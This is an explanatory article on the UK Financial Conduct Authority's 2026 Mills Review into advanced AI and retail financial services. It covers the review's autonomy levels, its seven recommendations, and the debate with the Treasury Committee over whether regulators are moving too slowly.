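# The Mills Review: the UK Financial Conduct Authority's inquiry into advanced AI and retail finance

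## What the Mills Review is and which rules it examined

The Mills Review is an inquiry into how advanced artificial intelligence could affect retail financial services in the United Kingdom by 2030 and beyond. Retail financial services are the banking, payments, credit, insurance, savings, investments and pensions that firms sell to individuals and small businesses. The Board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned the inquiry, and Sheldon Mills led it. The final report came out on 6 July 2026 and contains seven recommendations.

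The FCA regulates how financial firms design and sell products, treat customers and behave in markets. It authorises firms to do business, supervises them and takes action against those that break its rules. Its statutory aims are to protect consumers, preserve the integrity of markets and promote competition, and it has a secondary objective to support the growth and international competitiveness of the UK economy. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, decides which activities the FCA regulates. The UK has no dedicated AI regulator.

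### Origins, timetable and scope

Mills was already an FCA executive when he took on the Review. According to the PSR, the payments regulator that also appointed him to its board, he was a senior director at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, before he joined the FCA in November 2018. He became its executive director for consumers and competition in December 2020. He was also the executive sponsor of the Consumer Duty, the FCA's main rule on the treatment of retail customers. Before the Review opened, the FCA had confirmed that he would step down within months (Nazir, *FCA executive Sheldon Mills to depart*). In the foreword to the final report, *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills (2026) calls himself "an almost former regulator". A departing executive may find it easier to ask awkward questions, but Mills was also judging rules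 he had helped to build, and he wrote in the foreword that he was proud of them.

The FCA had settled its general position on AI before the review began. Its launch announcement, *Mills Review to consider how AI will reshape retail financial services*, states that the FCA does not plan AI-specific regulation and will rely on its existing rules, which set principles and outcomes and leave methods to firms. The FCA also runs an AI Lab, launched in 2024, where firms can test AI systems with its support. The review looks further ahead because of the arrival of AI agents, systems that take actions towards a goal, such as moving money or switching a product, as well as answering questions. The project's landing page, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), describes a future in which AI will initiate transactions and carry out decisions within agreed limits.

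In *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*, a speech given the day after the launch, Mills (2026) said that the existing regulatory frameworks developed when systems changed occasionally, models behaved predictably and responsibility clearly sat within the firm. AI challenges all three assumptions. A bank may now depend on a model that another company updates weekly, and a fault in that model can harm customers within hours. Even so, Mills said the Review "does not change our regulatory approach".

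The FCA published the call for input, a paper asking for evidence, on 27 January 2026, and Mills gave his speech the next day. Respondents had four weeks, until 24 February, to make submissions. Between 21 and 29 April, the research firm Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 holders of day-to-day bank accounts, a fifth of whom said they were likely to use AI that acts autonomously within pre-set goals. The Review team also held focus groups, met regulators abroad and drew on 140 written submissions from firms, trade bodies, consumer groups, technology providers and others. The final report appeared on 6 July. Mills wrote that developers had by then released more than 20 frontier models since he began work in late 2025, and that what had started as a question about 2030 had become more pressing.

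The call for input, the FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), sets out four themes:

- how AI technology could evolve, including more autonomous systems and the suppliers behind them;
- what this could do to markets and firms, including competition and the UK's standing as a financial centre;
- how consumers could gain or lose, and how their behaviour might change;
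- how regulators may need to change in response.

Under these headings Mills asked, among other things, whether banks and insurers, big technology companies, specialist intermediaries or the consumer's own AI agent will control the main customer relationship after 2030. Mills also asked whether AI systems could do the work of a financial adviser while staying outside the rules that bind advisers. The final report arranged the answers differently. It treats advances in AI capability as the driver of change and describes four resulting shifts, in how firms operate, how consumers deal with them, who holds market power, and how fast fraud and cyber attacks spread.

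The review excluded wholesale markets, where financial institutions deal with one another, and wider social effects such as those on employment. Mills kept the option of considering them where they affect retail customers. He gave the example of cheap AI investment tools that could bring more ordinary savers into the capital markets. The FCA is studying AI in wholesale markets separately.

The call for input also limited the possible answers by describing explicit recommendations for major changes to regulation or law as "premature" and defining the task as working out how to apply the existing frameworks. The final report's conclusion that those frameworks remain sound should therefore be read with some care, since the inquiry did not begin with an open choice between keeping and replacing them. However, Mills did test them one by one, and in places he went further than the January call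 for input had suggested.

### The sentence about non-human intelligence

Some of the launch coverage focused on a single sentence in Mills's introduction to the call for input. Mills wrote that it was "entirely plausible" that agentic AI systems, neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain) and quantum capability would come into widespread use, and then added, "We may even encounter forms of non-human intelligence surpassing human reasoning." In the next paragraph, Mills wrote that none of this was science fiction and that all of it was "squarely within the range of what could happen in the next decade". Mills also cautioned that "change may prove more incremental", because human habits and institutional inertia slow adoption and practice often falls short of expectations.

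The headline in the trade publication Computer Weekly, *FCA launches review as ‘non-human intelligence’ surpassing human reasoning is plausible*, merges the first two sentences. It takes its adjective from the sentence on agents and quantum technology and applies it to the one on superhuman reasoning. The article quotes both sentences correctly but omits the caveat about incremental change, skipping from "the next decade" to a later passage in which Mills disclaims any certainty about the pace of AI. The FCA's press release contained none of this language.

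The headline distorts what Mills said, but only slightly. His "none of this" covers both sentences, so he did include intelligence beyond human reasoning among the things that could happen within ten years. He did not call it likely, and he used a weaker verb for it, "may even encounter", than for the technologies he named first. The final report is more cautious and does not assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human ability across a wide range of valuable work) will arrive by 2030. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see approach" to AI only a week before the headline, which probably contributed to it.

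### The rules under examination

The Mills Review examined a handful of regulatory regimes, most of which predate the current wave of AI. Some determine whether a service falls under the FCA's authority, others govern how firms treat customers and who is accountable for mistakes, and two aim to keep services running.

The regulatory perimeter is the legal line between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that do not. A business is inside the perimeter if it carries on a specified activity, in relation to a specified product or investment, "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. This depends on the activity rather than the kind of company or technology, so a bank, a technology firm or a dentist, in Mills's example, may need permission for the same thing. The Treasury sets the perimeter, and the FCA can recommend changes to it.

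UK regulation also distinguishes between financial advice and guidance. Regulated advice is a personal recommendation that takes account of someone's circumstances, and only authorised firms may give it. Guidance gives information or narrows the options without telling the person what to do. For example, a firm that explains how a pension fund works is giving guidance, but it is giving advice if it tells a saver to move her pension into that fund based on her age and debts. Only about 9% of consumers receive traditional regulated advice, and policymakers call the shortfall the advice gap.

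Targeted support is the FCA's attempt to fill part of that gap. It allows authorised firms to recommend a course of action on pensions or investments to a group of customers who share characteristics, without assessing each one individually. A firm might suggest a suitable type of investment to customers who hold far more cash than they are likely to need soon. A general-purpose AI service such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can already give a more tailored response than targeted support permits, because it can use one person's own figures.

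The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Products must meet buyers' needs and offer fair value, communications must enable customers to make informed decisions, and support must let them get the benefit of what they bought. Firms must also be able to show that they are meeting these requirements, and Mills expected that evidence to become harder to produce where an AI system makes thousands of small decisions over time.

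Under the Senior Managers Regime, firms make a named executive responsible for each important area of the business. The FCA must approve each executive, and a formal statement records their duties. If a breach occurs in their area, the executive is judged on whether they took "reasonable steps" to prevent it. They keep this duty when they hand a task to an AI system, though doing so may change what counts as reasonable.

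The operational resilience rules require firms to identify their important business services, which are those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to consumers or threaten the integrity of markets. Firms must set a limit on how long each service can be down and test whether they could stay within it. For AI, this means mapping which services depend on which models and cloud providers, and preparing for one of them to fail.

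The critical third party regime addresses the problem that a single firm can do little about a supplier most of its competitors also rely on. The Treasury may designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England then directly oversee the services it provides to the sector, while firms remain responsible for their own arrangements.

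The critical third party rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply only to companies the Treasury has designated, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) explains. The Treasury designated none for eighteen months, then published its first list four days after the Mills report. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the UK or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, with oversight from 13 July 2026. The list does not include specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The rules are technology-neutral, so they could cover any such developer that met the test for designation, and Lewis Silkin expects further designations in *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

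### Five levels of autonomy

To identify where these rules might come under strain, Mills classified AI systems by how much they do by themselves. In his January speech he used three stages: assistive AI that explains, advisory AI that recommends and autonomous AI that acts. He gave the example of Sarah, a working parent in 2030 whose agent moves her savings, flags overpriced insurance and switches her current account. The final report replaces the three stages with an autonomy spectrum of five levels, named after the role left to the human: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

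Moving savings to a better account illustrates the differences well. It also matters in practice, because £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts, according to the final report. Suppose a saver has £10,000 in an account that pays almost nothing.

At level 1 she is the operator. She asks the AI to summarise an account's terms or explain what a notice period is, but she finds the accounts, chooses one, opens it and transfers the money herself. At level 2 she is a collaborator. The AI draws up a comparison, she removes the accounts that lock her money away, the AI recalculates the interest, and they go on until she is satisfied.

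At level 3, where she is the consultant, the AI takes the lead. It plans the whole switch, including which account to use, how much to move and when, and asks for her preferences, such as how soon she might need the cash. At level 4, she is the approver. The AI fills in the application and prepares the transfer, but doesn't move the £10,000 until she approves.

At level 5 she is an observer. She has set limits in advance, perhaps that £2,000 must always be available to withdraw and that no money may go into an account with a fixed term of more than a year. The AI moves her money within those limits whenever a better rate appears, and she reads the record afterwards.

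The risks change along the spectrum. When the saver is an operator, the main danger is that she believes a wrong answer. As a collaborator or consultant, she may rely too much on the AI's ranking of accounts. An approver depends on how well the permissions and safeguards work. An observer may find out about a bad transfer only after it has happened, and then has to establish what she had consented to and who owes her compensation. Mills did not predict that every service would move through the whole spectrum, and he expected few parts of finance to become fully autonomous.

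He adapted the five roles from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by University of Washington researchers (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels. It traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and compares them with the levels of driving automation used for self-driving cars.

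Mills's version is milder than the original in two places. At Feng and colleagues' consultant level, the agent plans and carries out the work over long periods. The user can comment, ask for changes or pause it, but may have no means of taking over. Mills describes this level inconsistently. In his diagram the AI leads and the human gives guidance, but his executive summary says that the AI recommends "while the human decides". This matters for his legal conclusions, because it is easier to hold a manager accountable for a decision that a person made.

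Mills also softens level 5. In the essay, once the agent is running, an observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Mills's observers set boundaries beforehand, and within firms they "step in" when a system leaves its agreed parameters. His most autonomous level is therefore a form of supervised delegation, and his warnings about it concern systems that people still oversee.

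Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can instruct a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a simple one run unattended on a narrow task. Feng and colleagues propose certificates from an outside body that would cap a given agent's level of autonomy. Mills treats advancing capability as the main force pushing finance along the spectrum. The two views are compatible, but a better model does not by itself turn the saver from an approver into an observer. Somebody has to build the product that way, and a regulator can influence whether they do.

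### Where the rules come under strain

Mills rated each regime against each level. The Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty received the best ratings. He judged that both work effectively while the human is operator, collaborator or consultant, become more complex to apply when the human only approves, and reach what he calls a pressure point when the human observes.

The line between advice and guidance is affected sooner. It stays clear at the first two levels, blurs at level 3, when the AI makes personalised recommendations, and comes under pressure at level 4. The perimeter first comes under pressure at level 3, where a general-purpose AI service may be doing something that resembles regulated work without needing authorisation. Mills saw complications for operational resilience as early as level 1, because even the simplest AI tools may depend on the same few suppliers, and a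 pressure point at level 4, where one failure could disrupt many firms together. Matt Gregory, commenting in the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026), also picked out resilience and the perimeter as the areas likely to come under stress soonest.

These ratings are judgements informed by the submissions and meetings, and they depend on the softened definitions above. The rating of "operates effectively" for the Senior Managers Regime looks more generous if, as in the original essay, the human at level 3 only comments on a plan that the AI is already carrying out.

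### The seven recommendations

The final report asks the FCA to "consider" each of the following. In the fifth item, agentic finance means financial services in which AI agents search, decide or act for a customer. Open Finance is a planned scheme for sharing data from most of a customer's financial products through common standards.

| | Recommendation | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter | A review, within three to six months, of general-purpose AI services that consumers use for financial decisions |
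| 2 | Strengthen system-wide coordination and oversight | Closer work with other UK and foreign authorities, and a joint plan for AI incidents that hit many firms |
| 3 | Monitor the transition to autonomous models and adapt regulatory frameworks | Tracking firms along the spectrum and clarifying how the Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime apply |
| 4 | Scale up the FCA's AI Lab | An in-house capability to assess AI models and systems, with most emphasis on emerging ones |
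| 5 | Enable the foundations for agentic finance | Standards for authorising AI agents, identifying them and assigning liability, preferably through Open Finance |
| 6 | Build and adopt an AI-enabled agentic supervisory model | AI tools that monitor firms and markets almost continuously, with human supervisors making the key decisions |
| 7 | Develop a trusted public-interest AI-enabled financial capability service | A free service offering reliable financial information and guidance, built with public bodies and industry |

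The seven recommendations do not bind the FCA. Mills wrote that decisions "rest with the FCA Board and Executive". When the FCA published the report, its chair, Ashley Alder, thanked Mills, praised the existing reliance on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, and said that the recommendations built on work already under way. The statement did not commit the Board to any of them. Only the first recommendation has its own deadline, which is 6 January 2027 on Mills's timetable.

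As a longer-term step under the first recommendation, Mills proposed that the FCA seek direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, where the CMA already has powers, and under the Designated Activities Regime. That regime lets the Treasury bring a particular activity under regulation without requiring full authorisation. Only the government could grant the FCA these powers or change the regulatory perimeter.

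## The case for keeping the existing rules

Mills wanted the FCA to seek some extra powers, but he called for "progressive adaptation" of the existing framework rather than a new rulebook. This was close to what the FCA had been saying for at least a year before he reported. In a July 2025 speech, *Harnessing AI and technology to deliver the FCA's 2025 strategic priorities*, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that firms could develop AI services without new FCA rules. The FCA gave the Treasury Committee the same answer later that year, according to *AI regulation in financial services* by the law firm BCLP.

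### Outcomes and accountability

The main argument is that a rule about outcomes applies whatever technology a firm uses. Suppose an insurer sets its renewal prices with a spreadsheet, then moves to a machine-learning model, and later to an AI agent that reprices every policy daily. Under the Consumer Duty, it must show throughout that customers get fair value. A rule on how to test machine-learning models would not have covered the spreadsheet and might not suit the agent. Mills expects AI to make fair value harder to judge, because a price tailored to a customer's needs can look much like one that charges her more for nothing extra. But a regulator with an AI rulebook would also need evidence to tell the two apart.

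Similarly, an executive who hands a task to software stays responsible for it. Mills argues that in an AI arms race, some firms may pursue growth at all costs and treat fines as one more expense, and that a personally accountable executive has a reason to resist this. AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them in the executive's place. According to Mills, no firm argued for changing this model of accountability, though many were working out how to comply with it as they automate more.

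The FCA also argues that technology moves too fast for detailed rules. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), a speech given twelve days before the final report, that legislation "will never keep up". He accepted that some areas would still need detailed rules, but thought traditional rule-making would no longer work in others.

The way firms check their models lends some support to keeping the existing rules. Firms traditionally validate a model at a single point in time. Mills found that this often fails to address problems with general-purpose models, such as drift, where a model's performance changes over time, and hallucination, where its output is false or invented. A detailed rule written a few years ago might well have required this one-off check and left firms believing they had done enough.

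Rathi's example of buy now, pay later credit helps his case less than he suggested. The product took about six years to come inside the regulatory perimeter, and he pointed out that the FCA did not wait that long to intervene. However, the gap existed because the FCA's rules did not cover the product, and an outcomes-based rule does little for the customers of a company that it doesn't bind.

### What firms asked for

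Mills reported that firms responding to the call for input wanted to know how to interpret the existing system and did not ask for a different one. The FCA had heard much the same at its AI Sprint, an event for industry and other participants in early 2025. *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*, by the law firm Linklaters, lists "regulatory clarity" among the four themes discussed there, meaning areas where the FCA could explain how existing rules apply to AI.

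Firms agree that they want clarity, but they differ somewhat on how much. TheCityUK, an industry body for financial and professional services, consulted its members for its submission, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*. Members wanted to know how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to specific uses of AI, particularly where supply chains are complex or a technology provider is unregulated. Some favoured non-binding, scenario-based examples, while others wanted the FCA to clarify the rules only where it had evidence of a clearly defined problem. The second group presumably worries that a regulator's examples soon become a checklist, even if they are not binding.

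All this is good evidence of what firms want, but weaker evidence of what would protect their customers. Firms bear the cost of new rules, and the call for input had already described recommendations for major legal change as premature. Firms also report problems with the present approach. A Latham & Watkins article in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes firms that welcome the FCA's refusal to write AI rules but have found it challenging to apply the existing ones in "new and untested scenarios".

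### Growth and the comparison with the EU

The FCA's leaders also rely heavily on the regulator's secondary objective, growth and competitiveness. Rathi said the UK could not become a leading AI economy without finance at the centre, because only finance can supply the investment, infrastructure and trust that would speed up adoption elsewhere. He cited studies suggesting that more than 80% of financial firms were already adopting AI, and concluded that the question was now the scale of adoption. Mills argued that certainty about how the Consumer Duty applies to AI would encourage innovation and attract foreign investment. He also expected that clearer guidance on "reasonable steps" would make senior managers more confident about adopting autonomous systems.

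That is an argument for certainty, and it doesn't necessarily mean the UK should avoid AI-specific rules. A precise rule can be easier to comply with than a principle, and an executive who can't tell what would count as reasonable may put off a useful project. Mills also thought that higher productivity would benefit consumers only where firms stay accountable and competition is strong enough to make them pass on the gains.

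The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sorts AI systems by risk and imposes specific duties on the riskier ones. It has been in force since August 2024. High-risk systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, and those that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Companies that build or use these systems have duties on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A lender in Paris can therefore look up what the law requires of its credit-scoring model, while a lender in London has to work out what good outcomes and reasonable steps mean for the same model.

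The EU AI Act's timetable gives some support to the view that detailed AI law is hard to get right. The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. For uses such as credit scoring, the duties would start by December 2027 at the latest. The need for more time does not show that the duties themselves are wrong.

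The British and EU approaches also differ less than they seem to. The EU's AI Act treats a bank that follows existing EU rules on internal governance as meeting parts of the Act's requirements, and a British firm whose high-risk systems produce results for use in the EU may have to comply with the Act anyway. Firms can also find detailed standards without an AI law. Mills noted that where there is no full framework, they often turn to voluntary ones, such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

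### Is "sound but under strain" a stable position?

Mills's ratings of the regimes qualify his own conclusion. The table below gives the labels he used.

| Regime | 1 Operator | 2 Collaborator | 3 Consultant | 4 Approver | 5 Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational resilience | Increasing complexity | Increasing complexity | Increasing complexity | Pressure point | Potential system-level failure mode |
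| Regulatory perimeter | Operates effectively | Increasing complexity | Emerging pressure point | Pressure point | Potential regulatory framework mismatch |
| Advice and guidance boundary | Operates effectively | Operates effectively | Increasing complexity | Pressure point | Potential regulatory arbitrage |
| Consumer Duty | Operates effectively | Operates effectively | Operates effectively | Increasing complexity | Pressure point |
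| Senior Managers Regime | Operates effectively | Operates effectively | Operates effectively | Increasing complexity | Pressure point |

When the FCA explains why it needs no AI rules, it relies most often on the two regimes that come out best, the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime. Both govern what happens inside an authorised firm. The regimes that come under strain earlier deal largely with what lies outside the firm, such as a shared supplier or an unauthorised chatbot. A regime can work as designed and still miss a risk. Mills wrote that the operational resilience regimes still function as designed, and that AI may create a new category of risk through dependencies that firms share.

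Mills's summary of the table is more favourable than the table itself. Introducing his recommendations, he wrote that existing regulatory levers "continue to operate effectively" while the human is operator, collaborator or consultant, but his ratings support this for only two of the five regimes. Even the Senior Managers Regime's good rating at level 3 is conditional, because he thought accountability there might require people to challenge the AI's output effectively.

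At level 5, the labels for the first three regimes describe something more serious than strain. A "mismatch" between the perimeter and the market would mean that the perimeter no longer captured the companies with the most influence over consumers. Mills partly accepted this, writing that certain frameworks "will require adaptation" as systems move beyond level 4, and that the direction of change was clear even if the pace was not. His defence of the existing rules is therefore partly a claim about timing. It is strong for AI that assists people, but weakens as firms and consumers delegate more to it.

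Whether the case for keeping the existing rules lasts depends on how quickly the FCA can adapt, which varies by regime. The FCA can explain on its own what the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime require, but only the Treasury can move the regulatory perimeter or designate a critical third party. The FCA therefore has least control over the rules that come under strain first. Mills's long-term proposals reflect this. As well as the powers over digital markets and designated activities, he suggested that the FCA ask the government to strengthen its powers over critical third parties, which currently cover only systemic issues.

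For the rest, Mills relied on monitoring. Under his third recommendation, the FCA would also expect better evidence that firms control their systems, and would use what supervisors learn to decide whether the rules need to change. He also wanted the FCA to make rules faster. The recommendation sets no threshold, such as a share of transactions that agents carry out unsupervised, at which new rules would replace guidance. This leaves the FCA room for judgement but makes it easy to keep putting off new rules. The law firm Slaughter and May suggests in *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* that the most pressing issue may be whether supervisory capacity can keep pace.

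Mills pointed out that future models may be less opaque than current ones, and that better tools for checking them before and after deployment could help senior managers show they had taken reasonable steps. If both happen, the Senior Managers Regime might work better at level 5 than his table implies. Neither would do much to resolve the difficulty with the regulatory perimeter, which is legal.

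### Testing as an alternative to rules

Instead of writing AI-specific rules, the FCA helps firms build and test AI systems under existing ones. Baxter reported in *FCA to support firms overcome challenges in implementing AI* that the AI Lab opened on 17 October 2024 with four parts: AI Spotlight, AI Sprint, the AI Input Zone, and the Supercharged Sandbox and testing. AI Spotlight showcases firms' experiments, and the Input Zone collects views on policy. The FCA has since added AI Live Testing and, more recently, what Rathi called an Agentic Academy.

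The Supercharged Sandbox is for firms that are still developing an idea. It gives them high-performance computing, enriched datasets and advanced AI tools, according to the trade publication FOW (2026). The chip company Nvidia supports it, and in June 2026 Rathi said Google would soon join. Mills told the Sandbox's showcase in January that the 23 firms in the room had been chosen from 132 applications.

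AI Live Testing comes later in development, when a firm wants to try a system in real-world conditions with the regulator's support and oversight. A lender might, for example, build an assistant for customers in arrears in the Sandbox and then apply to test it with some of those customers. In a September 2025 feedback statement, the FCA explained that firms apply during a fixed window and describe their intended use. The first window ran from 9 July to 15 September 2025, with work due to begin in October, and the second was to open before the end of the year. The FCA planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each, but said it might accept more depending on the range of uses proposed and how well they represented the sector.

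Testing lets the FCA see problems early, and lets a firm ask about a real system instead of guessing what a principle means. But the two cohorts total only 10 to 20 firms, in a sector where the FCA regulates tens of thousands. Other firms benefit only if the lessons are shared. The FCA expected the process to take about twelve months and promised an evaluation report at the end. *AI in financial services* (2026), guidance that the FCA published on 19 October and updated on 1 December, also uses material from Live Testing and the Sandbox.

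### Assessing models without certifying them

Mills's fourth recommendation would expand the work of the Lab, which now learns about AI mostly through the firms that apply to it. Mills proposed that the FCA build its own capability to assess models and systems, including general-purpose ones already in use, but with the most emphasis on new architectures and more capable models. FCA staff would work with developers and researchers before a model becomes embedded in banks and insurers, and would study whether advances in design could make it easier to explain and audit. The FCA would publish its findings. Mills argued that the FCA may need to understand how models behave without relying solely on what firms and developers tell it.

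He also wrote that this work should not become "a certification function". He gave little explanation, but the rest of his report suggests some reasons. A certificate describes a model as it was on the day of the test, and developers keep changing their models. How a model performs also depends on the firm using it, including the data the firm supplies and the limits it sets. The same model could be safe for summarising a mortgage brochure and unsafe for recommending a mortgage. A certificate might also weaken the Senior Managers Regime, because an executive could cite the regulator's approval as proof of reasonable steps, and the FCA would then share responsibility for a product it didn't run.

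Without certification, hundreds of firms may each have to assess the same model, which a small adviser is much less able to do than a large bank. It may also be hard in practice to publish evidence about models without in effect certifying them. If the FCA published evidence that a popular model often miscalculates pension tax, few firms would want to defend using it for that purpose. The finding would have the same effect as refusing certification, and perhaps firms would start to assume that the FCA approved of models it had not criticised.

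Mills wanted the capability to stay small and practical, without large-scale infrastructure. It is uncertain whether a small team could assess frontier models independently, particularly as it would depend on developers for access. He acknowledged this tension, writing that success would depend on keeping the analysis independent while securing real use cases and technical expertise.

### The FCA's response since July 2026

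In a July statement that the FCA published with the report, Ashley Alder treated the Review largely as support for the existing approach. The industry also reacted favourably. Sanders (2026), in *'An essential guiding light for firms'*, found that experts broadly welcomed the recommendations, although some warned that regulators and firms would need to stay aligned. As of early December 2026, the Board does not appear to have responded formally to the seven recommendations.

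The FCA instead issued guidance and did other practical work. Its good practice guidance of 19 October concentrates on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, as Latham & Watkins explains in LawFuel. In it, the FCA gives examples of good and poor practice under existing rules. The FCA also warns firms about "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026).

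The guidance was only partly a response to Mills. The FCA had announced it before his report came out, and the Treasury Committee, which thought regulators were moving too slowly, had asked for similar guidance by the end of 2026, a deadline the FCA met. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the committee wanted comprehensive, practical guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on the level of assurance expected of senior managers. Examples of good practice can show reasonably well how the rules apply, but they are less suited to explaining the level of assurance expected, because a manager who has copied a good example still can't be sure that it was enough.

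Latham & Watkins also reports that an FCA speech accompanying the guidance confirmed that the regulator was building the Review's recommendations into its current work. This is the clearest sign that the FCA accepts their general direction, but it falls short of a dated programme against which Parliament or consumer groups could measure progress.

Firms may learn more from supervision than from guidance. In *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, Law360 reported lawyers' warnings that the FCA was preparing to act on failings it had detected at more than 200 companies. If the lawyers are right, the FCA would be showing that it can enforce the existing rules against poor uses of AI, but failings on that scale would also suggest that many firms had not understood those rules.

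On 19 November the FCA (2026) also launched a platform that collects real examples of AI adoption across financial services, so that firms outside the Lab can see what others are doing. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), published five days later, sets out expectations for those developing and deploying agentic products in finance, and is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA can hold an authorised bank to such expectations through the Consumer Duty and the bank's senior managers, but it cannot do this with a technology company that carries on no regulated activity.

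## The case that regulators are moving too slowly

The most prominent critics of this approach are the MPs on the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA. The committee opened an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025 and published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January, a week before Mills published his call for input. The MPs accused all three authorities of a "wait-and-see approach" that risked serious harm.

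Their complaint was about current uses of AI. By the FCA's own figure, more than 75% of UK financial firms were already using it when the Review opened. In Financial Planning Today's *Financial overseers’ approach to AI risks ‘serious harm’*, the Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the authorities were responsible for ensuring that safety mechanisms kept pace with this use. She said she did "not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI-related incident.

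### What the Committee asked for

The Committee made three main demands. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need. It told the Treasury to designate "the major AI and cloud providers" as critical third parties by the same date. It also told the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, so that firms would be ready for market shocks caused by AI. In a stress test, firms work out whether they would survive a severe but imaginary event that the authorities describe.

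The MPs were openly impatient about the second demand. The power to designate suppliers had existed for more than a year, and the Treasury had never used it. They asked the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, to monitor progress and, if necessary, use its formal power to make recommendations to the Treasury.

Meeting these demands would not require an AI law. The guidance would explain existing rules, the stress tests would extend a familiar tool, and Parliament had already passed the powers over suppliers. Someone can therefore agree with the FCA that its rules are broadly right and still think it has been slow to apply them. The Personal Finance Society, a professional body for financial advisers, took roughly this view. In CII's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee’s report on AI in financial services*, policy director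 Matthew Connell welcomed the MPs' findings and said that good governance could deal with the risks without AI-specific regulation.

Some of the critics' best evidence comes from the Bank's own account of its work. In 2022 the Bank and the FCA published a joint discussion paper on how their rules applied to AI. Respondents said that live guidance or examples of best practice could help because the technology was changing so fast. The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice in October 2026, four years after that paper. In the meantime, firms had the FCA's 2024 AI Update, which explained how its framework applied, and existing guidance on operational risks, which a joint group of authorities and industry compiled in May 2025. But in 2026 many firms still found it hard to apply the rules to new uses of AI.

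### How the three authorities replied

The Committee published the replies on 16 April 2026. All three authorities rejected the "wait and see" label (Wiles, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026) and pointed to the rules that already apply to AI.

The Treasury said it supported safe adoption of AI and agreed that the risks needed managing, but disputed that the framework was ineffective. According to Regulation Tomorrow, it said it was gathering evidence on suppliers and expected to make its first designation decisions during 2026. That timetable would produce some decisions by the Committee's deadline, but the Treasury did not say which companies it would choose or whether they would include AI developers.

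The FCA cited its Supercharged Sandbox, the 2024 AI Update and a year of extensive contact with industry about how firms use AI and how generative models compare in accuracy. It also welcomed the government's plan to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces. That may help with scams, but the Act deals mainly with illegal content and the protection of children, and it isn't obvious that it would cover a lawful but wrong answer about a pension. The FCA said the Mills Review would add to its evidence.

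The fullest reply came from Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, listed several years of work:

- principles for managing the risks of models, which the Bank issued to banks in 2023 and intended to build on in 2026;
- a survey of AI adoption that the Bank and the FCA run every two years, with the fourth edition due in 2026;
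- an AI Consortium, set up with the FCA in May 2025, in which firms and authorities study problems such as reliance on a few model providers;
- a template for dividing security responsibilities between AI suppliers and financial firms, and two severe cyber attack scenarios for firms to test themselves against, both from the joint industry group;
- roundtables with banks and insurers, and joint work with the government's AI Security Institute on the risks of advanced AI agents.

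Given this much activity, "wait and see" is unfair if it means that officials were ignoring the subject. But most of these items are ways of learning about AI or optional material for firms. The main exception is the 2023 principles, which supervisors expect banks to follow, but they predate most of the agentic systems that worry the critics.

Breeden wrote that the Bank "will not hesitate to act when justified". The Committee could fairly reply that this is what it meant by waiting. The Bank believes it should intervene once there is evidence of a risk that warrants it, while the Committee thinks some of the preparation should come before that evidence. Breeden also cited the roundtables as evidence that industry had welcomed the Bank's flexible approach. Their participants came from the firms the Bank regulates, so this evidence has the same weakness as the responses Mills relied on.

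### What the authorities had delivered by December 2026

| Recommendation | Deadline | Response | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical FCA guidance on consumer protection and senior managers | End of 2026 | The FCA promised further guidance | Published on 19 October, updated on 1 December |
| AI-specific stress tests by the Bank and the FCA | None given | The Bank agreed that the tool is valuable and described its scenario work | Scenario work under way in April, with no commitment to a dedicated test |
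| Designation of major AI and cloud providers | End of 2026 | The Treasury expected to make its first decisions in 2026 | Nine suppliers designated, among them four cloud providers but no specialist AI developer |

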